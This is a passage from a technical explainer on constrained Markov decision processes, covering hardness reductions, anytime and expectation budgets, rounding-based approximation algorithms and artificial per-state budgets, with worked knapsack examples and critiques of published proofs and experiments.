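π′ₕ(history) = the action a with π(a | history) > 0 that maximises rₕ(s, a) + E[ Vₕ₊₁(next history) ]

In this formula V is the value of continuing with the original policy π. The proof then needs two inductions:

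- **Cost, from the first step forward.** Both policies start from the same state. If π could have produced the history so far, it could also have produced the next one, because π′ only takes actions that π might draw. Every run of π′ is therefore a possible run of π, and its running total never exceeds the highest running total of π.
- **Value, from the last step backward.** Suppose π′ earns at least as much as π from step h + 1 onward. At step h, π earns an average over the actions it might draw, and π′ takes the best of them. A maximum is at least as large as any average, so π′ also earns at least as much from step h onward.

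For example, a policy that packs either item 1 alone or items 2 and 3, each with probability ½, has a mean value of 12. The construction replaces this random choice with the better of the two packings, which has a value of 14. The argument works for almost-sure constraints and for several budgets at once, because every possible run of the original policy already satisfies all of them.

It fails for expectation constraints, where a run under budget can offset a run over budget. In the policy worth 15.6, the better draw is always to pack item 2, but packing it every time raises the mean weight to 11.

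### Hamiltonian cycles

In the knapsack CMDP, a deterministic policy has the same total cost in every run, so its mean cost equals that total. The reduction therefore also proves that finding the best deterministic policy under an expectation constraint is NP-hard. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) had already proved this for infinite-horizon discounted problems, using a different reduction in which the difficulty comes from the structure of a network.

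A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every node of a network exactly once. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed cycle is quick to check. Kalinowski and Mohammadian (2019) note in *Feasible bases for a polytope related to the Hamilton cycle problem* that the problem remains NP-complete for directed networks that can be drawn without crossings and have at most two arrows out of each node.

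Eshragh, Filar and colleagues (2018), in *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures*, describe Feinberg's construction. Each of the n nodes becomes a state and each arrow becomes an action that moves the agent along it with certainty. The agent starts at node 1, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a visit after t steps the weight γᵗ. A stationary deterministic policy always leaves a node by the same arrow. If it returns to node 1 every k steps, its discounted number of visits there is

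1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + … = 1 / (1 − γᵏ)

A policy that starts at node 1 and returns every k steps makes 1/(1 − γᵏ) discounted visits to node 1, and one that never returns makes 1. A stationary deterministic policy repeats itself once it revisits any node, so k is at most n, and k = n means that it visits every node before returning. The network therefore has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when some stationary deterministic policy makes 1/(1 − γⁿ) discounted visits to node 1. With γ = 0.9 and five nodes, this target is 2.44, while loops of four, three and two steps give 2.91, 3.69 and 5.26.

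This target is an equality, but a single budget is enough if the reward favors time away from node 1. Let each step spent at another node earn 1 and cost 1, with the same discounting. The weights of all steps sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the budget is 10 − 2.44 = 7.56. A policy that never returns to node 1 costs 9, which exceeds the budget. Among policies that do return, those with longer loops spend more time away and earn more. The best feasible policy therefore follows the longest loop through node 1, and it earns 7.56 only if that loop is a Hamiltonian cycle.

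A randomised policy can hit the target without visiting every node. In an example from Eshragh and colleagues, the agent at node 1 takes the loop 1 → 4 → 5 → 1 with probability γ² = 0.81. Otherwise it goes to node 2 and moves back and forth between nodes 2 and 3 forever. Its discounted number of visits v satisfies

v = 1 + γ²·γ³·v, so v = 1 / (1 − γ⁵) = 2.44

Linear programming finds such policies quickly, but it offers no practical way to pick out the corners of the program that correspond to Hamiltonian cycles. Kalinowski and Mohammadian report that in random networks, only an exponentially small share of the feasible bases (the sets of variables that define the corners) correspond to Hamiltonian cycles.

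*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same test outside constrained problems to prove that even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

### Two budgets and no feasible policy in sight

When there is only one constraint, whether expectation, almost-sure or anytime, a feasible policy is easy to find if one exists. Backward induction computes the policy with the lowest cost, and if that policy exceeds the budget, so does every other policy. This method no longer works with two constraints, because lowering one cost may raise the other.

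McMahan and Zhu show how hard the problem becomes by a reduction from Partition, the NP-hard problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The CMDP again has one state and two actions, and each step handles one number. The action "left" charges the number to the first budget, and "right" charges it to the second. Each budget is half the sum of the list. The two costs always add up to the full sum, so both stay within budget only if each is exactly half.

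For the list 3, 5, 8, a feasible policy puts 8 on the left and the other two on the right. For the list 3, 5, 6, no policy is feasible because each budget is 7 and no group of these numbers adds up to 7.

The problem stays hard even if the algorithm may return less than the optimal reward. An algorithm that guarantees a reward of V\* − ε or V\*(1 − ε) within both budgets must find a feasible policy whenever one exists, which solves Partition no matter how large ε is. McMahan and Zhu point out that this rules out every non-trivial approximation of the reward, including those much weaker than an FPTAS.

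The result also covers randomised policies under anytime and almost-sure constraints, because randomisation does not help there. Under expectation constraints, tossing a coin for each number puts half the sum on each side on average, so a feasible randomised policy always exists, even for numbers such as 3, 5 and 6 that cannot be split equally. Finding a feasible deterministic policy remains NP-hard.

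### Jumps in the optimal value

The jumps in value that a small budget cut can cause under anytime constraints already occur with a single step. Suppose the agent can either do nothing, at no cost and for no reward, or pay a cost of 1 to earn x. Under an anytime constraint, the optimal value is

- V\*(B) = x if B ≥ 1
- V\*(B) = 0 if 0 ≤ B < 1

If x is a million, lowering the budget from 1 to 0.999999 loses the whole million, and so does raising the cost to 1.000001.

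The optimal value is continuous in the rewards, although it can jump when the costs or budgets change. If each reward changes by at most η, the set of feasible policies stays the same and the value of any policy changes by at most Hη, so the optimal value also changes by at most Hη. McMahan and Zhu prove this continuity, and conclude from the jumps that continuous methods such as linear programming fail for anytime constraints.

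Some algorithms save time by rounding costs or rewards to a coarse grid. Rounding costs up can make the best policy look infeasible and lose nearly all the reward. Rounding them down keeps the best policy available but may let the agent exceed the budget. Rounding rewards has only a small effect on the optimum, but with two or more constraints, finding a feasible policy is still hard.

### Costs that dwarf the margin

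Allowing a small overspend avoids the hardness of feasibility only if the costs are not too large compared with the margin. In the knapsack problem with whole-number weights and a whole-number limit B, an additive margin ε below 1 changes nothing. For example, any selection that weighs at most B + 0.5 also weighs at most B. For a larger ε, McMahan and Zhu multiply all weights and the limit by 2ε, rounded up to a whole number. All totals are then multiples of a number larger than ε, so the margin still allows no additional selections.

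A relative margin grows with the budget, so this scaling does not make the problem hard when such a margin is allowed. Costs of mixed sign do, because large costs and large refunds can cancel, so the budget, and with it the margin, can be tiny. McMahan and Zhu prove this with another reduction from Partition. In a slightly adapted version, the first step refunds the sum of all the numbers, and at each later step the agent can take or skip one number, at a cost of twice its size. The reward always equals the cost, and the budget is 1.

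For the list 3, 5, 8, the agent receives a refund of 16 and can then accept costs of 6, 10 and 16. All possible totals are even, so if the relative error ε is below 1, a total within the limit of 1 + ε can be at most 0. The total is 0 when the accepted numbers make up half the sum of the list, as with 8 alone. For 3, 5, 6, which can't be split evenly, the refund is 14 and the highest total within the limit is −2. A policy that earns at least the optimal reward and costs at most 1 + ε therefore shows whether the list can be split evenly. For larger values of ε, the same argument works if the refund and the offers are scaled up while the budget stays at 1.

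Making the refund compulsory fixes a gap in the published proof. In that proof, the refund is an optional item, and the goal is a selection with a value of at least 0 and a weight of at most 1 + ε. An empty knapsack meets both conditions even when the list cannot be split.

McMahan and Zhu's approximation algorithms therefore run in polynomial time only if the largest cost is at most a polynomial multiple of the budget's size or 1, whichever is larger. This is no real restriction under an anytime constraint with non-negative costs, because no feasible policy can take an action that costs more than the budget. In their driving example, a feasible route cannot include a stretch of road that uses more fuel than the tank holds.

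### A budget for every node

Exact solutions remain hard to compute even with small costs when the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem. McMahan (2025) proves this by a reduction from the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to find a route through a graph that visits every node exactly once. In the reduction, the states are nodes, the actions are arrows between them, and each node has a constraint that records whether the agent has reached it.

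One way to complete the reduction is to have the agent start at a given node of an n-node graph and run for n steps. Each step at a node incurs a cost of K, which counts against that node's own budget of K. An agent at a node without exits stays there and incurs the cost again at each remaining step. The budgets allow only one step at each node, so an agent that stays within them must visit all n nodes. A deterministic policy is therefore feasible exactly when it follows a Hamiltonian path.

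The reduction must still work when a policy may exceed each cost limit by ε. If K = 1 and ε = 1, the agent may visit a node twice, and the reduction fails. If K = 2ε, a second visit brings the cost to 4ε, above the relaxed limit of 3ε, so every policy within the relaxed limits follows a Hamiltonian path. A larger ε only requires a larger K.

McMahan's proof instead suggests shrinking the budget to offset ε. This works for an algorithm that must find a policy within the relaxed limits whenever one exists. But a bicriteria algorithm may also report, correctly, that no policy meets the original budgets. If each visit costs 1 and each budget is 1 − ε, no policy meets the budgets in any network, so the algorithm can give this report whether or not a Hamiltonian path exists. Scaling the costs avoids this problem because some policy meets the original budgets whenever there is a Hamiltonian path.

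The construction needs as many constraints as nodes, but McMahan's result only requires the number of constraints to grow at least as fast as some fixed root of the input size. Adding unused states enlarges the input without adding constraints, so the construction also covers these slower growth rates. For example, a network of 100 nodes padded to a million states has 100 constraints, the cube root of the number of states. The padding increases the input size only polynomially. The result does not apply when the number of constraints is fixed or grows only logarithmically.

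McMahan's hardness result cannot apply to randomised policies under expectation constraints unless P = NP, because linear programming solves those problems exactly for any number of constraints. McMahan states the result without naming a class of policies, but the main text of his paper deals with deterministic ones. A three-node network shows where the proof would fail for randomised policies. Arrows lead from node 1 to nodes 2 and 3, which have no exits, so there is no Hamiltonian path. An agent that tosses a coin at node 1 and spends the remaining two steps at the node it reaches visits each node once on average. It meets all three expectation budgets, although every run visits one node twice and misses another. Almost-sure and anytime constraints rule out such averaging, and the hardness extends to randomised policies.

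### Which problems are hard

The table covers finite horizons and assumes that P ≠ NP. Costs may have many digits, but their magnitude is at most polynomial in the input size. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time for a fixed ε, and an ε-feasible policy exceeds each budget by at most ε. For chance constraints, the probability limit also loosens by ε. McMahan notes that a single chance constraint already makes feasibility hard.

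| Constraint | Policies | Number of constraints | Optimum | Feasible policy | ε-feasible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | randomised | any | easy | easy | easy |
| Expectation | deterministic | 1 | NP-hard | easy | easy |
| Expectation | deterministic | 2 or more, fixed | NP-hard | NP-hard | easy |
| Almost-sure or anytime | either | 1 | NP-hard | easy | easy |
| Almost-sure or anytime | either | 2 or more, fixed | NP-hard | NP-hard | easy |
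| Chance | either | 1 or more, fixed | NP-hard | NP-hard | easy |
| Expectation | deterministic | growing as a root of the input size | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Almost-sure or anytime | either | growing as a root of the input size | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

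## Rounding the cost spent so far

Adding the cost spent so far to the state lets an ordinary planner handle an anytime budget, but the number of augmented states can grow exponentially. McMahan and Zhu give an exact algorithm that tracks only the running totals that can occur, and an approximate algorithm that rounds these totals to a grid when there are too many to track. The approximate algorithm loses no reward and exceeds the budget by at most a chosen margin.

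### Planning with the running total

Let c̄ be the cost spent before the current step. The planner begins by listing the augmented states (s, c̄) that can occur, from the first step to the last:

1. At step 1, the list contains only the start state with a total of 0.
2. In augmented state (s, c̄), an action is allowed if c̄ + c ≤ B for every cost c that it might incur.
3. For each allowed action, each cost c it might incur and each next state s′ it might lead to, the planner adds (s′, c̄ + c) to the list for the next step.

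Working forward keeps the list short because it includes only totals that can occur. A planner that started from the last step would not have this list and would have to handle every number up to B.

Backward induction then runs on the finished list:

Vₕ(s, c̄) = max over allowed a of [ rₕ(s, a) + E[ Vₕ₊₁(s′, c̄ + c) ] ]

The mean is over the next state s′ and the cost c. This is the usual Bellman recursion, restricted to allowed actions.

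An allowed action cannot break the budget at the current step, but it may lead to a dead end. For example, a car with one unit of fuel left might enter a road whose only exit requires two. The recursion assigns the value −∞ to an augmented state without allowed actions, so the planner avoids every action that might lead there. If the start state has the value −∞, no feasible policy exists. If every state has a zero-cost action, dead ends cannot occur, and the list contains exactly the augmented states that feasible policies can reach.

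The total is all the agent needs to remember about its past costs. If two runs stay within the budget and reach the same state at the same step with the same total, any plan that is safe after one is safe after the other and earns the same reward from there on. Using this fact, McMahan and Zhu prove by backward induction that no feasible policy can earn more than the recursion's value from any safe history, and by forward induction that the resulting policy never leaves the list, where every total is at most B. Some methods for training neural networks use the same idea by giving the network the remaining budget, B − c̄, as an input.

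### Cost diversity

The cost diversity D is the largest number of different totals on the list at any one step. Suppose an agent considers four items in turn, with a budget of B = 10. The items weigh 3.4, 2.7, 4.6 and 1.3 and are worth 7, 5, 9 and 3. After the first item the total is 0 or 3.4, and after the second it is 0, 2.7, 3.4 or 6.1. By the end there are 14 possible totals, one for each of the 16 selections except the two that weigh more than 10, so D = 14. The best selection is items 1, 3 and 4, which weigh 9.3 and are worth 19.

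Each of the H steps has at most S·D augmented states, with A actions each. If an action has at most n possible costs, it leads to at most n·S new augmented states. Building the list and running backward induction therefore each take O(HS²AnD) time, and storing the policy takes O(HSD) space.

Everything except D is part of the problem's description, so the exact method is fast whenever D is small, as it is when the costs have few digits. The four weights above are multiples of 0.1, so totals within the budget can take at most 101 different values. Forty such items would allow about a trillion selections, but the planner would still need at most 101 totals per step.

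McMahan and Zhu state this in terms of binary digits. If each cost has k bits of precision, including any sign bit, then

D ≤ (H · 2ᵏ⁺¹)ᵐ

for m constraints. With one constraint, 10 bits and 100 steps, D is at most 204,800, and each extra bit doubles the bound. The method is therefore fixed-parameter tractable: for a fixed number of constraints, its running time is exponential only in k. If k grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size, the running time is polynomial.

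The bits have to be counted with all costs expressed in one common unit, so a problem that mixes costs of 0.001 and 1,000 needs about 20 bits, even though each number is short to write down. McMahan and Zhu also note that real computers store numbers with fixed precision, which makes the exact method polynomial in any real system. This is true but helps only a little, as they partly concede. At 32 bits, the bound on D is already 8.6 billion times the horizon.

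### Rounding in knapsacks and shortest paths

Researchers have used rounding to shrink such tables for half a century. Ciccarelli and Furini (2026), in *A tight 1/3-approximation algorithm and fully polynomial-time approximation schemes*, credit the first published FPTAS for the knapsack problem to Ibarra and Kim. *(1-ε)-Approximation of Knapsack in Nearly Quadratic Time* (2023) dates Ibarra and Kim's paper to 1975.

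The standard scheme, as Ciccarelli and Furini set it out, rounds the rewards. For H items, let r_max be the largest reward of any single item that fits in the knapsack. The algorithm rounds every reward down to a multiple of

ℓ = ε · r_max / H

and fills in a table with the lowest weight that achieves each total reward. The rounded rewards add up to at most H²/ε units, so the table has polynomial size. Rounding loses less than ℓ per item, or less than ε·r_max altogether. Since the most valuable item fits by itself, r_max is at most the optimal reward, and the relative loss is at most ε. The weights stay exact, so the selection always fits.

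An algorithm can also round the weights and leave the rewards exact, which achieves the full optimal reward but may exceed the capacity slightly. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly Approximating Knapsack in Subquadratic Time*, note that the best running time is the same whether the algorithm rounds weights or rewards. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is H + 1/ε², and a standard conjecture about a basic operation on sequences implies that no algorithm can do much better. Allowing both errors lowers the time to H + 1/ε^1.75.

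The restricted shortest path problem is even closer to a constrained Markov decision process, lacking only randomness. The goal is to find the shortest route through a network whose total delay stays within a limit, so the nodes are states, the roads are actions and the delay is the cost. Ashvinkumar, Bernstein and Karczmarz (2024), in *Faster Approximation Algorithms for Restricted Shortest Paths in Directed Graphs*, trace the exact table method to a 1966 paper by Joksch. For whole-number delays, its running time is proportional to the delay limit times the number of roads. Two algorithms from 2001 combine this kind of table with rounding. One rounds the delays and finds a route at least as short as the best permitted one, with a delay of at most 1 + ε times the limit. The other, by Lorenz and Raz, rounds the lengths instead, so it keeps to the delay limit but may return a route up to 1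 + ε times as long as the best permitted one.

A suitable unit for rounding the objective depends on the optimal value, which is unknown at the start. *Improved Approximation Schemes for the Restricted Shortest Path Problem* (2017) describes the usual remedy of computing a rough estimate of the optimum before choosing the unit. For shortest paths, finding this estimate can take longer than solving the rounded problem. A planner that rounds costs can skip this step because the budget is given.

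Random outcomes make rounding harder to justify. Halman and Nannicini (2018), in *Toward breaking the curse of dimensionality*, give an FPTAS for stochastic problems with a single divisible resource, such as the water in a reservoir. It computes values at selected resource levels and interpolates between them. This works because the costs are convex, so the values between two levels stay close to a straight line. Under an anytime budget, the value can jump between neighbouring cost totals, so interpolation has no useful error bound. McMahan and Zhu therefore round the totals instead and accept a small overspend.

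### Rounding down

The approximate algorithm replaces the true total c̄ with a tracked total ĉ, which is always a multiple of the rounding unit ℓ. It starts at 0 and grows by each cost rounded down:

ĉₕ₊₁ = ĉₕ + ℓ · ⌊cₕ / ℓ⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. The planner lists augmented states and runs backward induction as in the exact method, but with ĉ in place of c̄. When the agent carries out the policy, it updates ĉ by the same rule and looks up its next action in the table.

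With ℓ = 1, the planner accepts all four items in the example:

| Item | Worth | Cost | Rounded cost | True total | Tracked total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.7 | 2 | 6.1 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.6 | 4 | 10.7 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.3 | 1 | 12.0 | 10 |

The tracked total ends at exactly 10, so the planner treats the selection as within budget. The selection is worth 24, which is 5 more than the true optimum of 19, but its true cost is 12.0.

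The overspend cannot grow beyond Hℓ. Rounding a cost down removes at least 0 and less than ℓ, so over a whole run of H steps

tracked total ≤ true total < tracked total + Hℓ

The left-hand inequality implies that a policy that keeps the true total within B also keeps the tracked total within B, so the planner can still choose any feasible policy. Rounding does not change a policy's reward, which depends only on states and actions, so the planner's best policy earns at least V\*. The right-hand inequality implies that the true total stays below B + Hℓ, because the planner keeps the tracked total at or below B. In the example this limit is 14, and the actual cost is lower because the four roundings remove only 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.0.

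The errors add up because the agent discards the remainder at every step. Rounding the true total at each step would keep the error below ℓ, but the agent would have to remember the true total, so the number of augmented states would not shrink.

Negative costs are also rounded down. With ℓ = 1, a refund of 2.3 counts as a refund of 3, so the tracked total is still too low rather than too high. But large refunds could push the tracked total down without limit and make the grid infinite. McMahan and Zhu prevent this with a cut-off. Let c_max be the largest possible cost of a single step. If the total after step h is at most B − (H − h)·c_max, the remaining steps cannot push it over the budget, even if each costs c_max. All totals below this level are equally safe, so the planner raises them to it, rounded down to the grid. The proof then needs one extra case, in which the true and tracked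 totals are both too low for the remaining steps to exceed the budget.

The cut-off leaves at most Hc_max/ℓ + 2 tracked totals. If costs are never negative, the tracked total lies between 0 and B, so B/ℓ + 1 values are enough.

### Choosing the rounding unit

To limit the overspend to ε, the planner sets

ℓ = ε / H

This gives at most H²c_max/ε + 2 tracked totals. For a single constraint, the running time is

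O( H⁵ · S² · A · c_max² / ε² )

which is HS²A times the square of the number of tracked totals. The square arises because a random cost might take the agent from any tracked total to any other. This also means that the algorithm can handle costs with infinitely many possible values, such as a fuel consumption that varies continuously with the wind. If each action has only n possible costs, n replaces one of the two factors, and the time falls to O(H³S²An·c_max/ε).

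With m constraints, the agent must track a separate total for each, and the running time becomes O(H⁴ᵐ⁺¹S²A·c_max²ᵐ/ε²ᵐ). Halving ε makes the algorithm 4 times slower with one constraint and 16 times slower with two. If each total can take 11 values, two constraints give 121 combinations and five give 161,051. The running time is polynomial only if m is fixed, which is consistent with the hardness results for problems with many constraints.

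An agent without a model of the environment can run a standard learning algorithm on the same augmented states, provided it knows an upper bound on c_max. Ignoring logarithmic factors, McMahan and Zhu give a bound of

H²ᵐ⁺³ · S · A · c_maxᵐ / (γ² · εᵐ)

runs to learn, with high probability, a policy whose value is within γ of the best in the rounded problem. For one constraint, halving the permitted overspend doubles the number of runs, while halving γ quadruples it.

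The relative version sets

ℓ = ε|B| / H

so that the overspend is at most ε times the size of the budget. If no single cost exceeds x|B|, there are at most xH²/ε + 2 tracked totals. The costs can therefore be astronomically large, as long as the budget is of similar size.

Non-negative costs make the relative version even faster, because the maximum number of tracked totals, B/ℓ + 1, simplifies to H/ε + 1. With 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the agent needs to track at most 1,001 totals, whatever the budget. For the additive version, the maximum is HB/ε + 1. The published proof uses c_max instead of B in this formula, which gives too low a count when many small costs fit into the budget.

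Almost-sure constraints need a small change. The planner checks the total against B only after the last step, since refunds may bring an earlier excess back down. The grid must therefore also cover totals from B up to Hc_max, which widens it to 2Hc_max − B but leaves the error bound unchanged. McMahan and Zhu use the same technique for budgets that change from step to step. For discounted problems without a final step, they cut the run off once all later costs total at most ε.

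### Keeping strictly within the budget

If the planner must not overspend, it can run the same algorithm with a budget of B − ε. In the example with ℓ = 1, the worst error is 4, so the planner uses a budget of 6. It picks items 1, 2 and 4, whose rounded costs are 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Their total value is 15 and their true total cost is 7.4.

Let OPT(b) be the highest value of any policy feasible under budget b. The planner is now guaranteed a value of at least OPT(B − ε). In the example, OPT(6) is 12, from items 3 and 4 at a total cost of 5.9. The planner achieves more than 12 because rounding lets it use some of the reserve, but less than OPT(10) = 19.

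A finer grid helps in this example. Each entry below gives the value of the planner's selection, with its true cost in brackets.

| ε | ℓ | Grid points from 0 to 10 | Planning with 10 | Planning with 10 − ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 24 (12.0) | 15 (7.4) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 21 | 21 (10.7) | 17 (8.6) |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 81 | 19 (9.3) | 19 (9.3) |

The two runs also bound the optimum V\* from both sides. Planning with the full budget gives a value of at least V\*, and planning with the reduced budget gives a truly feasible policy, so its value is at most V\*. When the two values agree, they equal V\*, which gives the optimum without an exact solution. At ε = 0.5, both values are 19.

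But for some problems, no ε is small enough. With the reduced budget, the true total is always strictly below (B − ε) + Hℓ = B, so the planner can never return a policy that spends the whole budget in some run. If item 4 weighed 2.0 instead of 1.3, the best selection would weigh exactly 10, and at every ε the planner would instead return a selection worth at most 17. When the optimal value jumps at a budget of exactly B, OPT(B − ε) can be far below OPT(B) for every positive ε. The planner may even report that no feasible policy exists when one does, for instance if the agent cannot avoid spending exactly B.

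Checking the true total during the run is not a reliable substitute. Suppose the agent follows the plan to take all four items but refuses any item that would exceed the real budget. It takes items 1 and 2, refuses item 3 because the total would reach 10.7, and takes item 4. This selection is again worth only 15. In other problems, the agent might reach a state where every action exceeds the budget, so it could not refuse them all.

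The relative version plans with a reduced budget of B/(1 + ε) and must compute its rounding unit from that budget. With B = 11 and ε = 0.1, the reduced budget is 10 and the worst error is 1, so the true total stays within 11. In their formal statement, McMahan and Zhu compute the unit from the original budget, which would allow an error of 1.1 and a total of up to 11.1.

### Tests on random knapsacks

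McMahan and Zhu tested their algorithms on knapsack problems whose item values and weights were random numbers between 0 and 1. The slowest of ten trials of the relative approximation with ε = 0.1 took about two seconds at H = 100, while the exact method took about a minute at H = 15. The number of selections grows from about 33,000 at H = 15 to about 10³⁰ at H = 100, so rounding removes the exponential growth in running time.

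The exact method could probably have been faster. The paper explains the method's running time by a count of 30·(2¹⁵)², or about 32 billion, which corresponds to the cruder bound HS²AD². That bound counts a comparison between every pair of totals. The tighter bound HS²AnD gives 30·2¹⁵, or about a million. A better implementation would handle somewhat longer horizons before the doubling made it too slow.

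The budget could not bind in these timing runs. It was 15 for 15 items and 100 for at most 100 items, and no item weighed more than 1, so taking every item was always feasible and optimal. McMahan and Zhu chose the budget of 100 to produce as many different totals as possible. The runs therefore measure how quickly the algorithm fills its table, but not how good its choices are.

The paper also reports a maximum of 0.0008 seconds for ε = 1 and calls this result even more striking. But with ε = 1, B = 100 and at most 100 steps, the rounding unit is at least 1. Every weight below 1 rounds down to 0, so the algorithm has no costs left to track.

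A comparison of the relaxed and strict versions gives better evidence of quality. It used horizons from 10 to 50 and budgets of 0.1 and 10, again with ten trials per horizon and ε = 0.1. Fifty items weigh 25 in total on average, so with a budget of 10 the planner had to leave many out. The two versions' values were close even in the trial where they differed most. The optimum lies between these values, so both versions were nearly optimal.

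McMahan and Zhu also compared both versions with the exact method at horizons of up to 16. The relaxed version matched the exact values in the reported trials, and the strict version did so in nearly every trial. These comparisons are less demanding than they look, because fourteen items together weigh 7 on average and rarely exceed a budget of 10, while a budget of 0.1 rules out about nine items in ten from the start.

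Random items also suit the strict version. Dozens of items usually include some light ones, so a planner that has to save a little weight can drop one at a small loss. The optimal value then falls gradually as the budget shrinks, and large jumps rarely arise by chance. Every item also had a fixed weight and there was only one state, so a list of items chosen in advance was optimal in every test and no policy had to react to a random cost.

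## Dividing a budget among possible next states

Under an anytime constraint, an agent can calculate its remaining budget from the cost incurred so far. This doesn't work under an expectation constraint, which limits the average cost over runs, because a low-cost run can make up for a high-cost one. McMahan therefore has the planner set a budget for each possible next state at each step. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary Markov decision process with the same optimal value, although solving that process exactly can still take exponential time.

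### Why the spent cost is not enough

Suppose an agent has an expected-cost budget of 1. Its first action has no cost or reward and leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. In X, the agent can earn a reward of 2 at no cost or 10 at a cost of 2. In Y, it can earn 1 at no cost or 4 at a cost of 2. The run then ends.

The agent's running cost is zero when it reaches either state. Choosing the cost-2 option in only one state adds ½·2 = 1 to the mean cost, which uses up the budget. Choosing it in both would bring the mean cost to 2, which exceeds the budget. The agent should choose it in X, where it earns 8 more than the free option, rather than in Y, where it earns only 3 more.

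Suppose the costly option in X gave a reward of 3 instead of 10. The agent should then take the costly option in Y. The best action in Y has changed, even though Y itself and the cost of reaching it are the same, so no rule based only on the current state and the cost incurred so far can be right in both cases.

Haviv's 1996 paper *On constrained Markov decision processes* contains a well-known example of the same effect. A process starts in state x and moves with equal probability to state y or to a group of states that it never leaves, where it spends 20 percent of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. In y, the agent can choose a future that earns 10 per step or one that earns 20 per step but spends 10 percent of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 percent. An agent that starts in y can choose the higher reward, but one that starts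 in x cannot, because its expected share would be ½·20 + ½·10 = 15 percent.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) proves that the optimal policy from x is still optimal at y if the limit there changes. The other branch exceeds the limit by 7.5 percentage points and is just as likely as y, so the limit at y must fall by 7.5 points, to 5 percent. The paper's formula computes this new limit from a known optimal policy, so a planner that is still searching for the policy has to find the limits at the same time.

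### Artificial budgets

An artificial budget is a limit the planner sets on the cost from one particular future state onward. In state s with a current budget of b, McMahan's planner picks an action a and an artificial budget b(s′) for every next state s′, subject to

cₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · b(s′) ≤ b

If the expected cost from each next state stays within its artificial budget, the expected cost from s is at most the left-hand side, which is at most b. The planner then repeats the process at each next state, with b(s′) as the current budget.

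In the example, the condition is ½·b(X) + ½·b(Y) ≤ 1. The table lists the main ways to divide the budget.

| b(X) | b(Y) | Mean budget | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 7, but over budget |

The best division is (2, 0), with a value of 5.5. An equal division leaves the whole budget unused, because a deterministic policy cannot use a budget of 1 in either state.

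If this were part of a longer problem, the planner would also need the best value for other budgets. It is 1.5 for budgets from 0 to just under 1, 5.5 from 1 to just under 2, and 7 for 2 or more. At an earlier step, the planner could then decide whether raising the budget here from 1 to 2 is worth more than using the extra unit elsewhere.

An artificial budget can be larger than the budget it comes from, as with b(X) = 2 here. A next state with a probability of 0.01 could receive a budget of 100 from a current budget of 1. Chong and colleagues warn that limits can become unreasonably loose in states the agent is unlikely to reach, but the expectation constraint permits such spending.

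Dividing a budget this way predates McMahan's paper. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) presents a Bellman equation in which the planner picks an action and a threshold for each next state. The equation covers expected costs and a family of risk measures that are built up one step at a time. The thresholds can be any sufficiently large real numbers, so the planner has infinitely many divisions to compare. McMahan restricts the budgets to a finite set and shows how to search it.

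Some methods avoid the search by restricting how the budget is divided. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a fixed rule for discounted problems:

b(s′) = V_c(s′) + (b − Q_c(s, a)) / γ

Here γ is the discount factor, V_c(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′ onward, and Q_c(s, a) is the lowest expected cost after taking action a in s. The rule gives each next state a budget of V_c(s′) plus the same surplus. This uses exactly the available budget on average, but it doesn't account for which states would gain the most reward from a larger budget. Without discounting, the rule gives X and Y a budget of 1 each.

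In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy chooses the next budget together with its action, before it knows the next state, so X and Y again receive the same budget. With a budget of 1 in each state, a randomised policy can take the expensive option half the time and earn an average of 6 in X and 2.5 in Y. The overall value is 4.25, compared with 5.5 for the best division.

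### Which cost criteria allow this

Artificial budgets work for any criterion that a planner can compute backward from the costs of the next states. McMahan calls a criterion shortly recursive if a deterministic policy's cost from step h onward has the form

Cₕ = cₕ(s, a) + f over all s′ of [ g(Pₕ(s′ | s, a)) · Cₕ₊₁(s′) ]

where Cₕ₊₁(s′) is the cost of continuing from s′ and the cost after the last step is 0. The function g turns the probability of a next state into a weight between 0 and 1. The function f combines two weighted costs into one, and applying it repeatedly combines all of them.

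| Constraint | f(x, y) | g(p) | Meaning of Cₕ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | x + y | p | mean future cost |
| Almost-sure | max(x, y) | 1 if p > 0, otherwise 0 | highest possible future cost |
| Anytime | max(0, x, y) | 1 if p > 0, otherwise 0 | highest possible running total from step h |

The 0 in the anytime version accounts for runs whose total cost peaks at the current step and later falls because of refunds. Chance constraints also fit the general form if the state includes the running cost.

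The definition places four conditions on f and g, which serve different purposes:

- f never decreases when one of its inputs increases. If every next state stays within its artificial budget, the combined cost therefore stays within the combined budget.
- f is associative, meaning that f(f(x, y), z) = f(x, f(y, z)). The planner can therefore add next states one at a time and remember only the combined cost so far.
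- f(0, x) = f(x, 0) = x, and g(0) = 0. A next state with zero probability then contributes nothing, and the planner can start its calculation from a combined cost of 0.
- f is 1-Lipschitz in each input, and so is the weighted combination of all the costs. If every artificial budget rises by η, the combined cost rises by at most η. The exact method does not need this condition, but it stops rounding errors from growing as the planner combines them.

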